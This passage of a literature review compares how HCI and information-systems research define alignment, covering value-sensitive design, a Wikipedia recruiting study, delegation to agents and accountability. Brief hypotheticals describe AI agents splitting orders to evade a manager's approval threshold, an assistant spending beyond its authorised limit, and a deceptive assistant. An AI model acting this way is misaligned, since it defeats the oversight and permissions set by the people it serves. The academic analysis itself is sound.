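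Often no such option exists. The UrbanSim team could not design for every resident's priorities, which included affordable housing, open space, room for business, short commutes and less government. It committed only to fairness, accountability and democracy. It left the other values to the residents, who could compare plans by choosing the indicators they cared about from a large set, such as the amount of farmland lost each year. The team's own values were hardly neutral, but they concerned how residents would debate the city's future and did not settle that debate.

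### Recruiting volunteers for Wikipedia

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, applied these ideas to an algorithm for recruiting new members to WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's articles on a subject such as medicine or military history. There had once been more than 2,000 of these projects, but in July 2017 about 500 were active, and only 12% of those had more than ten active members.

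According to Zhu and colleagues, an ML team normally chooses something to predict, trains a model on historical data and applies it to new cases. They objected that a single target rarely captures everything that matters, and that a model trained on the past tends to repeat it. Wikipedia had already had this kind of trouble when automated tools that removed poor edits also drove away well-meaning beginners. Its volunteers had also grown wary of researchers who experimented on them.

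Zhu and colleagues worked in five steps: understand the stakeholders, build prototypes, agree with the community on how to test them, run and revise them, and evaluate the results. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018), which Zhu co-wrote, describes the process as combining all three kinds of investigation.

The team identified three groups of stakeholders: newcomers, the organisers who run the projects, and Wikipedia as a whole. It posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects answered. It relied on published research for the other two groups.

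Organisers preferred recruits who already knew how Wikipedia worked, which conflicted with Wikipedia's need to keep the beginners it was losing. They also judged candidates by their interest in the subject, but research on more than a thousand projects had found that people with personal ties to existing members did well too. The organisers insisted on sending the invitations themselves, and one warned the team "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

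To handle value tensions, the team dropped any option that some stakeholders strongly opposed, which ruled out automatic recruitment. It favoured options that some liked and nobody much minded. Where preferences differed, it built several prototypes. To protect beginners, it ranked editors with 5 to 99 edits separately from those with 100 to 999, because a single list would have put the experienced editors on top.

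Four algorithms reflected the different ideas of a good match. Two of them looked at interests and two at relationships. The co-edit algorithm, for instance, compared the articles that a candidate and a current member had worked on:

similarity = articles in common / (√candidate's articles × √member's articles)

If the candidate has edited 25 articles and the member 100, with 10 in common, the similarity is 10 / (√25 × √100), or 0.2. Dividing by the square roots keeps a very active member from looking similar to everyone.

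The researchers published their plan on Wikipedia's forums before they began. Organisers read about the study in the volunteers' newspaper and signed up.

Over six months the team sent out four batches of recommendations, each with a short survey. After the first batch, organisers complained that some of the recommended editors were vandals, so the team filtered out anyone with a ban, a block or a warning. Organisers also did not find the explanations helpful, because they described the research behind each algorithm, so the team rewrote them to show why each editor might be useful to the project. The team withdrew the category-based and bonds-based algorithms because organisers could not follow the reasoning behind them. It later brought back the category-based one with a new explanation.

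**Results.** Sixteen organisers used the tool. They received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations.

| Algorithm | Ranks candidates by | Average rating (1 to 5) | Share invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Category-based | Similarity between the topics they edit and the project's | 2.36 | 16% |
| Bonds-based | Messages they have left for current members | 2.33 | 22% |
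| Co-edit-based | Articles in common with current members | 2.76 | 28% |

The simplest algorithm, which just counts edits, did best. Organisers invited experienced and inexperienced editors at almost the same rate, 34% and 32%.

The team then compared each editor's work for the project in the week before and the week after. It fell by 62% among experienced editors who had received nothing, but by only 19% among those whom an organiser had invited. The decline was 43 percentage points smaller for the invited editors, although Zhu and colleagues call this a 43% increase over the comparison group. The invited editors did not cut back their work elsewhere on Wikipedia.

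Organisers chose whom to invite, so they may have picked people who would have stayed anyway. In that case, the experienced editors they passed over should have done worse than the comparison group, by about 22 points if the recommended editors were otherwise typical. They did about 5 points worse, but the margin of error includes 22. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the organisers' help, reputation or choice of words made the difference.

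A standard invitation from the researchers had no detectable effect. This is probably the study's best evidence for the method, although this result also has a wide margin of error. Automatic invitations were the obvious design, but the organisers had objected to them before anyone wrote any code.

Beginners benefited less than the others. Organisers invited them just as often, but an invitation made no measurable difference to how much they edited. One replied that they couldn't find the project's page. The design gave beginners an equal chance of an invitation, but they needed help with the basics. It may matter that the team surveyed only the organisers at the start, and that the revisions it reports followed the organisers' comments. The beginners were indirect stakeholders, and the researchers knew them mainly from the literature.

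Zhu and colleagues admit that their method takes more time and effort than the usual one. They also leave open how to combine the views of large numbers of people who disagree. The later WeBuildAI project approached this problem by having models of individual stakeholders vote. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) applied the method to a system already in use, which scores the quality of Wikipedia edits.

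They use the word "value" more loosely than Gabriel does, treating it as interchangeable with motivations, perspectives, needs and interests. They therefore count an organiser's wish for experienced recruits as a value, while Gabriel would probably call it a preference.

### HCI takes up the word

When HCI researchers began to write about alignment by name, they sometimes meant something other than value-sensitive design. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of algorithms that assign pupils to schools, cites earlier work on "misalignment" between how a system puts a value into practice and how its users understand it. For example, a school district and its parents might all want fairness, but the parents might still find the district's formula unfair.

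Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) made "alignment" the central term of *Interactive AI Alignment*. They point out that with older software, a user chooses an operation, such as deleting a word. With AI, she describes the result she wants and the system works out how to produce it. They divide this exchange into three steps and define a form of alignment for each.

*Specification alignment* is agreement on what the system should do. A user who types "Write a TODO app" has not said which programming language to use or what the app should include. A good assistant would state its interpretation and let the user correct it. It might also have to correct the user, for instance by saying that it can't write in the language they want. This exchange is part of what Shen and colleagues call bidirectional alignment.

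*Process alignment* is agreement on how the system does the work. When a system writes code, for example, the user might choose which libraries it uses, or write some of the code herself because she wants to learn. If the system's actual process is too hard to follow, designers can offer a simpler substitute. One research system for spreadsheets writes code, translates it into plain language that the user can edit, and generates new code from her edits. People who tried it found that the translation helped them understand the code and find mistakes.

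*Evaluation alignment* means helping the user to check the result and, ideally, to understand it. A user who runs an app may see that it works without understanding why. The 2023 version of the paper called this third element "evaluation support", and a later revision made it a kind of alignment.

The assistant that ordered one sachet of coffee and Christiano's well-meaning buyer of apples would both have failed at the first step. Terry and colleagues would count buying the wrong fruit as a failure of specification alignment, and a question on the screen might have prevented it. They recommend checking beforehand when an action is expensive, risky or impossible to undo. Otherwise, it can be quicker to let the system guess and then fix the result.

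This is a useful addition to the ML definitions, because much of what a person wants from a system isn't settled until she starts using it. But Terry and colleagues consider only a user with a specific goal, and set aside AI safety, specification gaming and deceptive systems. A deceptive assistant could state the right specification and then do something else. The paper also leaves out indirect stakeholders. The woman who orders coffee could agree with her assistant at all three steps without either considering the growers. In this respect the paper is closer to Leike and colleagues, who consider one agent and one user, than to Friedman.

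Researchers have since used the three terms to criticize how laboratories test their models. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that developers think of alignment as something they do to a model, so they test the model and call it aligned. A model may score very well on truthfulness even though its users cannot verify its answers. Tests that grade single responses would miss this problem because it lies partly in the product around the model.

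### Which values, and who lists them

The most disputed part of value-sensitive design is its claim that some values are universal. Friedman and colleagues base this claim on psychological and anthropological research. For example, Inuit families in an igloo had no separate rooms, but their conventions gave people some privacy. Friedman and colleagues also say that a value will look more universal the more abstractly a researcher describes it. The Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design* makes a stronger claim, that certain values have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them.

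The chapter also lists 13 values that designers should consider, including privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability, courtesy and calmness. In 2009 Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected that a ready-made list can distract designers from the values people actually express. For example, a designer who looks for privacy will tend to find it. They wanted designers to do fieldwork earlier, so that local values could emerge before anyone classified them.

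Alan Borning, one of the chapter's three authors, came to share some of these doubts. In 2012 he and Michael Muller argued that the method claimed too much and that this discouraged people from using it. They proposed softening its position on universal values and stating where each list of values came from. They also wanted published studies to include more of what participants said and to make clear who the researchers were.

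Friedman and colleagues had called their list a prompt and "definitely not" a complete one, which answers part of the criticism. The universal claim may also matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. Even if everyone values privacy in the abstract, a designer still has to choose between a blurred picture and a clear one, and according to the chapter itself, cultures are likely to differ on that choice. The stronger claim matters more, because it gives a designer a reason to protect people whose own community would not. Without something like it, designers can use the method to describe a conflict between stakeholders but have trouble arguing that one side is wrong.

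Fahri Yetim suggested a procedure for settling such conflicts. *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design* (2011) recommends structured debate in which participants examine one another's values and goals, along with a method for questioning who has been left out. It draws on critical research in information systems, a rare case of HCI borrowing from business schools. Ten years later, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues still counted value tensions among the grand challenges of value sensitive design.

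Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tried the list out in four online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, 11 of them master's students, and presented the results at CHI in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*. The participants matched the 13 values to 20 cards from a Nokia toolkit, each of which suggests a step towards responsible AI, such as reviewing code or protecting sensitive data. Their choices agreed with those of Sadek and colleagues on 17 cards. On the other three, Sadek and colleagues had chosen accountability, while the participants chose informed consent, universal usability and human welfare.

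Almost all the participants struggled with the values "calmness" and "courtesy", words they would not use about AI. The list also omits transparency, a standard value in AI ethics. The closest value on the list is trust, but the two can conflict. If a system reveals that it is unsure of an answer, people may trust its competence less and its honesty more. Sadek and colleagues therefore want to update the list, which supports Borning and Muller's view that such lists reflect the time and place in which they were written.

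The participants then used the Nokia cards and a set from MIT to plan a responsible health chatbot. They produced 153 ideas with Nokia's cards and 77 with MIT's. Sadek and colleagues attribute the difference to Nokia's open-ended questions, but the participants had 20 Nokia cards and only 7 from MIT, so they produced more ideas per card with MIT's. Two of the four researchers worked at Nokia Bell Labs, though the participants saw a copy of the Nokia toolkit without the company's name.

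Participants liked the real cases on the MIT cards but complained that the Nokia cards raised problems without helping to solve them. One described the experience as being asked "have you considered this?" and having to answer "no, and I didn't have time to". No patients took part. Cards can remind developers that other people have values, but developers can't learn from them what those values are, which was the purpose of the original method.

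### Systems that keep learning

Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel argued in 2021 that machine learning makes value-sensitive design harder in two ways. Designers may not understand how a system reaches its results, so they can't easily tell which values it serves. And a system that continues to learn may drift away from the values its designers built into it. A recommendation system, for example, may behave differently after a month of use, whereas a browser that shows cookies in a sidebar will keep doing so until someone changes the code.

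They proposed three changes. First, designers should derive specific requirements from established principles for socially beneficial AI, such as privacy protection and fairness. Second, designers should distinguish values that a system must respect from values that it should actively promote, since a system should do more than avoid harm. Third, designers should continue the process for as long as the system is in use, monitoring it for unexpected effects and redesigning it if necessary. Their example is a contact-tracing app for COVID-19, which should promote public health while respecting privacy.

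The third change seems the most clearly needed. It resembles what Zhu and colleagues did for six months, although their algorithms were an easy test of it. Counting edits is simple to explain, and the system did not retrain between batches. Two of the four algorithms still baffled organisers, and a neural network would have been much harder to discuss with them.

The first change is in tension with the earlier criticism, because Le Dantec and colleagues wanted designers to rely less on lists drawn up elsewhere, and Umbrello and van de Poel give them another one. They have a reason for this, since designers can't consult stakeholders about behaviour that a system hasn't learned yet, but they can at least check it against general principles. Deriving a requirement from a principle doesn't ensure that a trained model will meet it in new situations, however. This is the problem of generalisation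 that Pachocki describes, and talking to stakeholders doesn't solve it.

General-purpose language models also make it hard to choose which stakeholders to consider. Friedman and colleagues noticed that for some designs almost everyone is an indirect stakeholder, and advised giving priority to people whom a system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. This excludes hardly anyone when hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot for everything from homework to medical advice. A hospital that builds a health assistant on the same model can still list the patients, relatives, nurses and doctors involved and talk to them.

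## Information systems research: alignment with the organisation

Information systems (IS) researchers tend to judge an AI system by how well it fits the aims, rules and lines of responsibility of the organisation that uses it. They begin with decisions such as who may overrule a hospital's health assistant, who checks its advice, and who explains a mistake to the patient's family. The hospital still has to make these decisions after it has listed everyone the assistant will affect.

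There are good reasons to define alignment relative to the organisation. Suppose a furniture shop's customer-service assistant receives a complaint about a broken table. Whether it may refund £400 without approval depends on the shop's rules. The assistant could not work this out from human values in general or from what the customer wants, and much of proper conduct at work depends on an organisation's rules in the same way. Organisations also have long experience of controlling people whose motives they can't see. A firm can manage without knowing whether its accountant is honest, as long as a second person approves each payment and an auditor checks the books. Christiano's definition of alignment depends on what a system is trying to do, which is much harder to establish than what it has done.

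A good system can also fail because of how people work with it. In *Taming artificial intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) mention restaurant inspectors who chose where to inspect by their own rules of thumb, even though an AI system's suggestions were more accurate. A better model would do little for diners if the inspectors ignored it too. Grote and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which the pilots could not override flawed software.

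For most of the field's history, IS researchers have used "alignment" to mean strategic alignment. A smaller body of work is about shared values within software teams. Research on whether AI agrees with human values came last.

### Strategic alignment

In *Information Technology Alignment and Innovation*, Chan, Krishnamurthy and Ghawe (2021) describe business and information technology (IT) as aligned to the degree that their goals, missions and objectives are consistent with each other. Henderson and Venkatraman (1990) set out the best-known model of this alignment in *Strategic Alignment*, a working paper that preceded their 1993 article.

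Firms had first used computers for payroll and accounts, then for whole business processes. By the time these researchers wrote, firms were using them to compete. American Express, for example, sent its cardholders copies of their receipts with each monthly statement. Customers liked this, but storing and posting the paper slips was becoming too expensive. Optical scanning and laser printing let the company keep the service at a lower cost. Its technology had become part of what it sold, so managers could no longer settle the strategy first and leave the computing department to support it.

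The model has four domains, each with three kinds of choice.

| | Business | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the market | Which products and markets to enter; what to do better than rivals; which alliances, joint ventures or licences to use | Which technologies to draw on; which technical strengths to develop, such as reliability; which partnerships or contracts to use to obtain them |
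| Inside the firm | Structure and reporting lines; workflows; staff skills | Applications, data and equipment; development and maintenance work; technical skills |

Agreement between the top and bottom of a column is *strategic fit*, and agreement across a row is *functional integration*. Eastman Kodak's decision to hand its data centres over to IBM belongs in the top right-hand box, and the choice of whether to centralise the development of its own systems belongs in the bottom right.

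Henderson and Venkatraman argue that matching two boxes at a time is not enough, because a change that improves one match can upset another. They recommend that managers work through at least three boxes in sequence. In "strategy implementation", managers begin with the business strategy, organise the staff to carry it out, and then build the internal systems. In "technology exploitation", they begin with what new technology makes possible, revise the business strategy, and then reorganise the staff. Full strategic alignment covers all four boxes, and in its strong form managers work through them in both directions so that they question every starting point.

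One firm in their field research went through both of those sequences, and so considered every box, but its managers still found the process ineffective. They had examined the link between business strategy and organisation twice but had never checked whether the computing department could build what the technology strategy required. Trouble moving from old systems to new ones was a major reason the project failed.

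None of the twelve choices concerns whether the strategy is good for anyone outside the firm. The model represents employees as skills and reporting lines, and customers as a market. A lender that planned to sell loans to people who couldn't repay them could make all four boxes match perfectly. In Russell's terms, the borrowers' welfare would be one of the variables missing from the objective. Henderson and Venkatraman did not claim to cover it, since their subject was competitive advantage. Even for that purpose, they declined to offer the model as a recipe until they had tested it with data.

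Later evidence on whether alignment improves firm performance is mixed. Benbya, Leidner and Preston (2019) reviewed 29 articles for the *MIS Quarterly Research Curation on Information Systems Alignment*, which covers the journal from its first issue to November 2018. They describe a 2014 meta-analysis by Jennifer Gerow and others that found a positive relationship between alignment and performance across studies, but a negative one in some situations. The relationship may be negative when a firm spends so much effort on planning that it neglects the work itself, or when its top executives agree on a strategy without involving the managers who have to carry it out.

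A close fit can also make a firm rigid. Chan and colleagues give the example of a Chinese shipbuilder that spread its IT decisions across the company. This let it respond quickly to customers in good times, but in a downturn the long discussions delayed changes that customers needed, and the company had to centralise. Researchers have therefore come to treat alignment as a continuing process. Benbya and colleagues conclude that periods of misalignment are beneficial because of the adjustments firms make in response.

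A firm that notices a poor fit between its information systems and its strategy has usually lost some money but can still change course. Few ML safety researchers would say the same of a misaligned AI system. Wiener worried that machines would act before anyone could intervene.

Some IS researchers now apply this oldest sense of the word to AI. Ikart's *Strategic alignment of artificial intelligence capabilities with business strategy and value creation* reviews research on how AI can serve a firm's strategy and finds that research fragmented. *Toward Assimilated Use of Agentic Information Systems*, a study at an Australian insurance company, describes scattered uses of AI as "misaligned with organisational priorities". This means that employees were using AI for things the company had not made a priority, though a computer scientist might read the phrase as a warning about the AI itself.

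### Values in the project team

Benbya and colleagues found that research on IS alignment had converged on three dimensions: strategic, operational and social. Values fall under the social dimension, which concerns communication and shared understanding between a firm's business and IT executives. The few studies of social alignment in MIS Quarterly had not examined whether it improves performance.

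*Aligning organizational values in systems development projects* (Cram, 2012) compares the values of project teams with the values built into the methods they use to develop software. An agile method, for instance, has programmers work in short cycles and change their plans often, which is a better fit for people who value flexibility than for people who value order. Cram interviewed developers, analysts and managers at three organisations, each with a different method, and coded the transcripts to find the dominant values of the teams and the methods. People described the work with satisfaction and enthusiasm when their team's values were close to those of the method, and were frustrated when the two were far apart.

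Three organisations are too few to show that the mismatch caused the frustration, and a team unhappy for other reasons might also have blamed its method. The interviews covered how people felt about the process. Cram suggests that a better match could also improve a project's performance, but presents this as a goal for managers and a question for later research.

These are values in the ordinary sense of what people consider important, and the idea that a method contains values is close to the claims of value-sensitive design. But the comparison doesn't include the people who use the finished software. Cram advises organisations to adapt the method to the team, which is sensible if the aim is a contented team but could be bad advice if the method's awkward demands protect someone else. The junior AI researchers who complained that they had no time for the questions on Nokia's cards were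 badly aligned with the method in Cram's sense, and dropping the cards would have improved the alignment.

### Delegating to a system that acts

IS researchers were late to study whether AI agrees with human values. Han and Nikou's review, *Artificial intelligence value alignment principles*, found that the leading IS journals had contributed too little to the topic between 2000 and 2020. The keyword index of JMIS lists only one article under "AI alignment", Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping's *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

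Researchers studying the use of information systems, including those using Davis's acceptance model, had generally treated the system as a passive tool that a person uses to reach a goal. In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021), Baird and Maruping argue that this view no longer fits "agentic" systems, which can start actions themselves and take on tasks with ambiguous requirements. They propose studying delegation instead of use.

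Svensson and Keller (2024) explain the framework in detail in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*. A *delegator* transfers rights and responsibilities for a task to a *proxy*. A person or a machine can take either role. Each party has *endowments* (its assets and abilities) and preferences. Delegation involves three activities. In *appraisal*, one party judges what the other can do. In *distribution*, the delegator hands over the rights and responsibilities, outright or after a negotiation that sets rules for the task. In *coordination*, the parties monitor progress and adjust the rules. The outcome affects the next appraisal.

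"Rights" here means permissions and doesn't imply that the machine has moral claims. The woman who wants coffee might give her shopping assistant the right to spend £10 from her account and responsibility for making sure she doesn't run out. When the single sachet arrives, she appraises the assistant again and asks to see the next order before it goes through.

If her assistant orders one sachet, it misses her goal. If it spends £60 on a yearly subscription to her favourite dark roast, it might serve the goal very well but exceeds its rights. If the shop runs out of coffee and the assistant tells nobody, it neglects its responsibility. The ML definitions deal mainly with missed goals. Under Christiano's definition, an assistant that bought the subscription because it thought she would be pleased would be aligned. An employer would probably be more concerned about the unauthorised £60, and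 so would many ML researchers if the assistant had broken into an account to get it.

Baird and Maruping's theory of how people and systems work together extends easily to alignment. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* makes this extension with the concept of "delegation fidelity". According to this theory, users care about speed and good results, but also about whether the AI kept to the goals, constraints and permissions they authorised. OpenAI's chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model should follow, distributes rights in much the same sense.

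Svensson and Keller applied the framework to 17 second-year students of information systems in Sweden who had used ChatGPT for programming assignments. In one small assignment, the students had to use it and were not allowed to write any code by hand. Rights and responsibilities passed only from student to chatbot, usually without negotiation. The students also did most of the coordinating, although the chatbot sometimes asked for clarification. These findings give little support to the part of the framework in which machines delegate to people. However, the study is a weak test of that part, because the chatbot acted in response to the students' prompts and their interviewer taught on the course.

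Responsibility is the most doubtful item on the list. A system can be responsible for a task in the sense that someone has assigned it the task, but answering for the result is different, and Svensson and Keller note that a human usually remains responsible in the end. Richter, Pfeiffer and Hinz object more generally that human teammates can form intentions, negotiate commitments and answer for them through relations that other people recognise, while AI can influence what a team achieves without taking on responsibility in that way. If the assistant spends the £60, the woman can take away its permissions, but she will have to ask the shop or the developer for her money back.

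### Who controls the system and who answers for it

Grote, Parker and Crowston's theory, published in the Academy of Management Review, is about the people in that last position. It starts from the principle that, to manage risk in any organisation, people should be accountable for the same things they control.

Grote and colleagues say that people control a system if they understand what it is doing, can predict what it will do next, and can influence it. They use Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a "forum", which might be an employer, a regulator, a court or the public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability gives people a reason to use their control to prevent harm.

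Accountability and control don't always go together. Doctors may have to answer to patients for a diagnosis that relies on an AI system they barely understand. A company that sells such a system may control how it works without answering to anyone for the diagnoses, which leaves it free to follow its own interests. The two problems are worse when they occur together and whoever has control passes the blame to someone who doesn't.

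AI makes this harder because a system that learns can become opaque to its own developers and keeps changing as people use it. Who should answer for it therefore depends on how much it adapts by itself. If the hiring program uses a simple formula that recruiters can inspect and correct, the recruiters should answer for its rankings, provided that the employer gives them time to think and doesn't punish them for overruling it. The developers answer for making the formula understandable. If the program is too complex to explain to recruiters, the developers should answer for the rankings as well. They can still keep some control, for example by freezing the program once it is accurate enough, so that new data cannot change it.

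Even the developers of a deep neural network may be unable to predict its results. In that case, they can confine the system to an "operating envelope". For instance, a face-recognition system trained only on well-lit photographs would be used only on well-lit photographs. If senior managers push developers to work at the limit of their abilities without proper safeguards, Grote and colleagues want the managers to be held responsible for what happens.

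This last step does not fit the principle perfectly. Senior managers probably understand the network less well than the developers do, so they would be held accountable for behaviour they don't control, although they do control the decision to build and release the system. Grote and colleagues choose them partly because accountability would motivate them to set up better testing and oversight. That seems right, but it is an argument about incentives and would apply even to managers who had no control over the system.

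Designers can use the operating envelope to exclude only the harmful behaviours they have thought of, a limit that ML researchers will recognise. They can stop a self-driving car from speeding, for example, but the vacuum robot's designers did not expect it to dump the dirt.

The system and its uses keep changing, so nobody can allocate control and accountability once and for all. Grote and colleagues want the people involved to negotiate from when they first decide what problem the AI should solve, and to continue for as long as it is in use. In a *distributive* negotiation, each party treats the other's gain as its own loss, so each tries to get as much control and as little accountability as possible. In an *integrative* negotiation, the parties look for exchanges that leave both better off. For example, a developer who makes the hiring program easier to understand gives up some control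 over it, but recruiters then make fewer mistakes and the developer is less likely to face a legal claim.

Grote and colleagues expect more integrative negotiation when the parties share information and try to see the problem as the others do. They also expect it to help if everyone accepts accountability for reducing risk. They expect control and accountability to match better when the parties govern the system jointly than when one firm sets the rules.

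They illustrate this with published cases. Researchers who built a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool with a public health agency chose a model that everyone could understand over a slightly more accurate but far more complex one. At a company developing a hiring tool, data scientists needed performance assessments from managers and employees, which caused tension. The human resources team persuaded staff that relying on data would improve hiring, explained the legal and ethical limits to the data scientists, and introduced a single standard for assessments across the company. Grote and colleagues' summary of that negotiation doesn't mention job applicants.

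Grote and colleagues also cite counterexamples. Uber has refused to disclose the algorithms that match its drivers with customers and rate their work, and Tesla frustrated a US safety regulator that wanted to know exactly how its Autopilot system worked. Grote and colleagues hope that shared governance and a common norm of accountability will make powerful firms more willing to give up some control. But a powerful firm would first have to agree to share governance, and these firms seem to have done well without it. Grote and colleagues are probably more convincing when they argue that firms fear lawsuits and bad publicity and that regulators can encourage a culture of accountability, although they also think that regulation struggles to keep up with fast-moving technology.

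The theory's six propositions still need testing, and they assume a simple arrangement in which one company develops AI for others to use. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home has no employer to negotiate on their behalf.

### Norms that people and machines learn

Negotiation takes time, but people and AI agents who work side by side have to adjust to one another constantly. *Guardrails for Human-AI Ecologies* (Grisold, Berente and Seidel, MIS Quarterly, December 2025) considers how they do this. An "ecology" is a group of people and AI agents who coordinate partly through social norms. Managers can write some of these norms in advance, but they have to let others emerge because they can't foresee every situation.

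Grisold and colleagues explain the process with predictive processing theory, according to which a mind constantly predicts what will happen and revises its expectations when it is wrong. They extend the theory to AI agents. Each member of the group has a model of how the others will behave. Correct predictions strengthen the existing norm. When predictions fail, the members update their models, and a new norm may form.

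A new norm can be harmful even if everyone follows it smoothly. For example, a firm might use AI agents to order supplies and require a manager's approval for anything over £500. The agents might learn that smaller orders go through immediately and begin to split large orders into small ones. Suppliers would get used to this, as would the managers, who would have less to approve. Everyone could then predict what everyone else would do, but the firm would have lost its check on spending without anyone deciding to remove it.

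Grisold and colleagues therefore want managers to set guardrails that take account of values, monitor what happens, and intervene when necessary, rather than leave everything to emergence. They also want systems whose behaviour is easy to predict, which is one of the three things Grote and colleagues count as part of control.

This approach addresses a problem that an objective written in advance does not, since the agents in the example might have started with a reasonable objective. It resembles Umbrello and van de Poel's advice to keep monitoring and redesigning a system while it is in use. It also partly resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to align AI with the norms of its social role, but they want the people affected to negotiate those norms, whereas Grisold and colleagues want managers to set the guardrails.

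### One hiring program, several verdicts

If the hiring program ranked applicants over 50 near the bottom because the company's past successful recruits were mostly young, most people would call this a failure of value alignment.

The program may be well aligned in Henderson and Venkatraman's sense. If the company's strategy is to hire cheaply and quickly, and the program helps it do so, then the technology fits the strategy. Strategic alignment is a separate subject from value alignment, though they share a word. Cram's version does concern values, but they are those of the developers and their method, and a team whose values matched its method could have built this program.

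Under Baird and Maruping's framework, the program has exceeded its rights if the company authorised it to rank applicants only within the limits of equality law. If the company set no such limit, the program has done what it was authorised to do. Any values that delegation puts into effect are therefore the delegator's. The framework is close to Leike and colleagues' definition, but adds limits and duties to the user's intentions.

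In Grote and colleagues' theory, much depends on who the forum is, meaning whom the recruiters answer to. If they answer only to an employer who prefers young staff, matching control with accountability will make the program discriminate more reliably. If they also answer to a court that enforces discrimination law, they have both the means and a strong reason to correct the rankings. Grote and colleagues say they do not consider what an AI system is for, only what makes its intended use more likely to succeed. They account only indirectly for people who are refused a job or a loan, arguing that matching control with accountability helps to achieve desired outcomes and avoid undesired ones, but the applicants and the employer may desire different outcomes.

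This is a theory of how an organisation can get values respected once someone with the power to ask questions holds them. It does not define value alignment, but putting any definition into practice would require something like it. ML researchers can specify that a system should be harmless, and designers can ask applicants what they consider fair, but neither step gives the company a reason to act on the result. The norm-based approach has a similar limitation, because the older applicants' chances depend on whether a manager thought of a guardrail for them.

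More recent IS work includes values in the definition of alignment. Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, defines "organizational-AI misalignment" as an inconsistency between an organisation's stated policy and what its AI system recommends. The hiring program is misaligned in this sense if the company has published an equal-opportunities policy. This is easy to check because the policy is in writing. But a company could remove the misalignment by deleting the policy, since the definition does not apply to a company without one.

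*Moral (Mis-)alignment in AI* (2026), a paper from a European IS conference, avoids this difficulty by bringing in other stakeholders. It argues that nobody can assess moral alignment from an AI system's design alone. Its example is a public dispute in which LinkedIn users complained that the site's ranking system was showing their posts to fewer people, which they described as a matter of fairness, transparency and access to opportunity. The paper accepts that such complaints are not definitive evidence of bias, but it counts them as perceived misalignment, even though the users had not set the system's goals.

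## Who cited whom

Some definitions from different fields are similar, such as Baird and Maruping's delegation framework and Leike and colleagues' definition. The researchers may have read one another's work or reached similar ideas separately, and their reference lists should help show which.

No published study appears to count citations among ML safety, HCI and IS research on alignment. Counts do exist for neighbouring fields, and two literature reviews show where their authors expected to find relevant work. The citations in a few of the reference lists can also be counted by hand.

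### Ways to measure contact between fields

The most obvious measure is *direct citation*, or how often papers in one field cite papers in another. Large fields attract more citations than small ones, so bibliometricians compare the raw total with the number expected if citations were random. If HCI papers made up 10% of the papers ML researchers could cite but only 2% of those they did cite, ML researchers would be citing HCI at a fifth of the expected rate.

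A citation is weak evidence that anyone read the work carefully, and it doesn't show that they agreed with it. Influence can also go uncited, as when a designer hears about indirect stakeholders in a lecture and uses the idea for years without citing Friedman. *We are Who We Cite* (2023), a study of influence between language processing and other fields, uses citation counts but warns against treating a low count as a reason to belittle a field or cut its funding.

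Bibliometricians can connect two papers that never cite each other by looking for earlier works that both cite, or for later papers that cite both. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) used the second method to map the journals behind research on trust in AI. Journals on human factors and ergonomics formed one main cluster, and journals on management, technology and economics formed another. Researchers studying trust in AI were drawing on fairly separate literatures, divided roughly between work on users and work on firms.

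Shared references can exaggerate contact. Many alignment papers quote Wiener, and two researchers who both quote him need not have heard of each other.

Co-authorship is stronger evidence of contact between fields than citation, since co-authors have at least talked. But it misses people who only read another field's work, such as an IS researcher who follows CHI but never writes with anyone who publishes there.

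All these measures depend on assigning each paper to a field, usually by venue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hope their cooperative game will help people design algorithms for human-robot interaction, and they cite a study of how a robot can move so that people can tell its goal. The study appeared at a robotics conference, so classifying by venue would not count it as HCI. Venue also works badly for ML safety, where important texts may never reach a conference, as with Christiano's definition of alignment, which is a blog post.

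### Evidence from neighbouring fields

Researchers mostly cite their own field. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) traced citations among language processing, ML and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have if authors had picked papers at random. Language processing and vision were the most isolated from each other, and only vision papers cited ML at close to the expected rate. These communities share much of their technique, so three communities that disagree about what counts as a good result would probably look even more separate.

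There is also some evidence that HCI has been losing readers in other fields. Chen (2023), in *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, collected citations to papers that appeared between 2010 and 2020 at CHI, CSCW and UIST, a conference on interface technology. Chen listed about 40 HCI venues and treated citations from anywhere else as coming from outside the field. Newer papers received a smaller share of their citations from outside. Older papers have had longer to reach other fields, but the decline remained when Chen counted only citations from the first five years after publication.

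The share of citations from outside HCI can fall even as their number rises. If a conference's papers drew 40 of 100 citations from outside in one year and 60 of 200 in a later year, the share would fall from 40% to 30% while outside citations rose by half. Chen acknowledges that HCI may have grown faster than other fields, or that its venues may have become more interdisciplinary. The data also end in January 2023, before most HCI papers that use the term "alignment" were published, and do not separate ML from IS or any other outside field.

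The most relevant large studies compare AI safety with AI ethics. AI ethics is not the same as HCI, and neither study includes IS.

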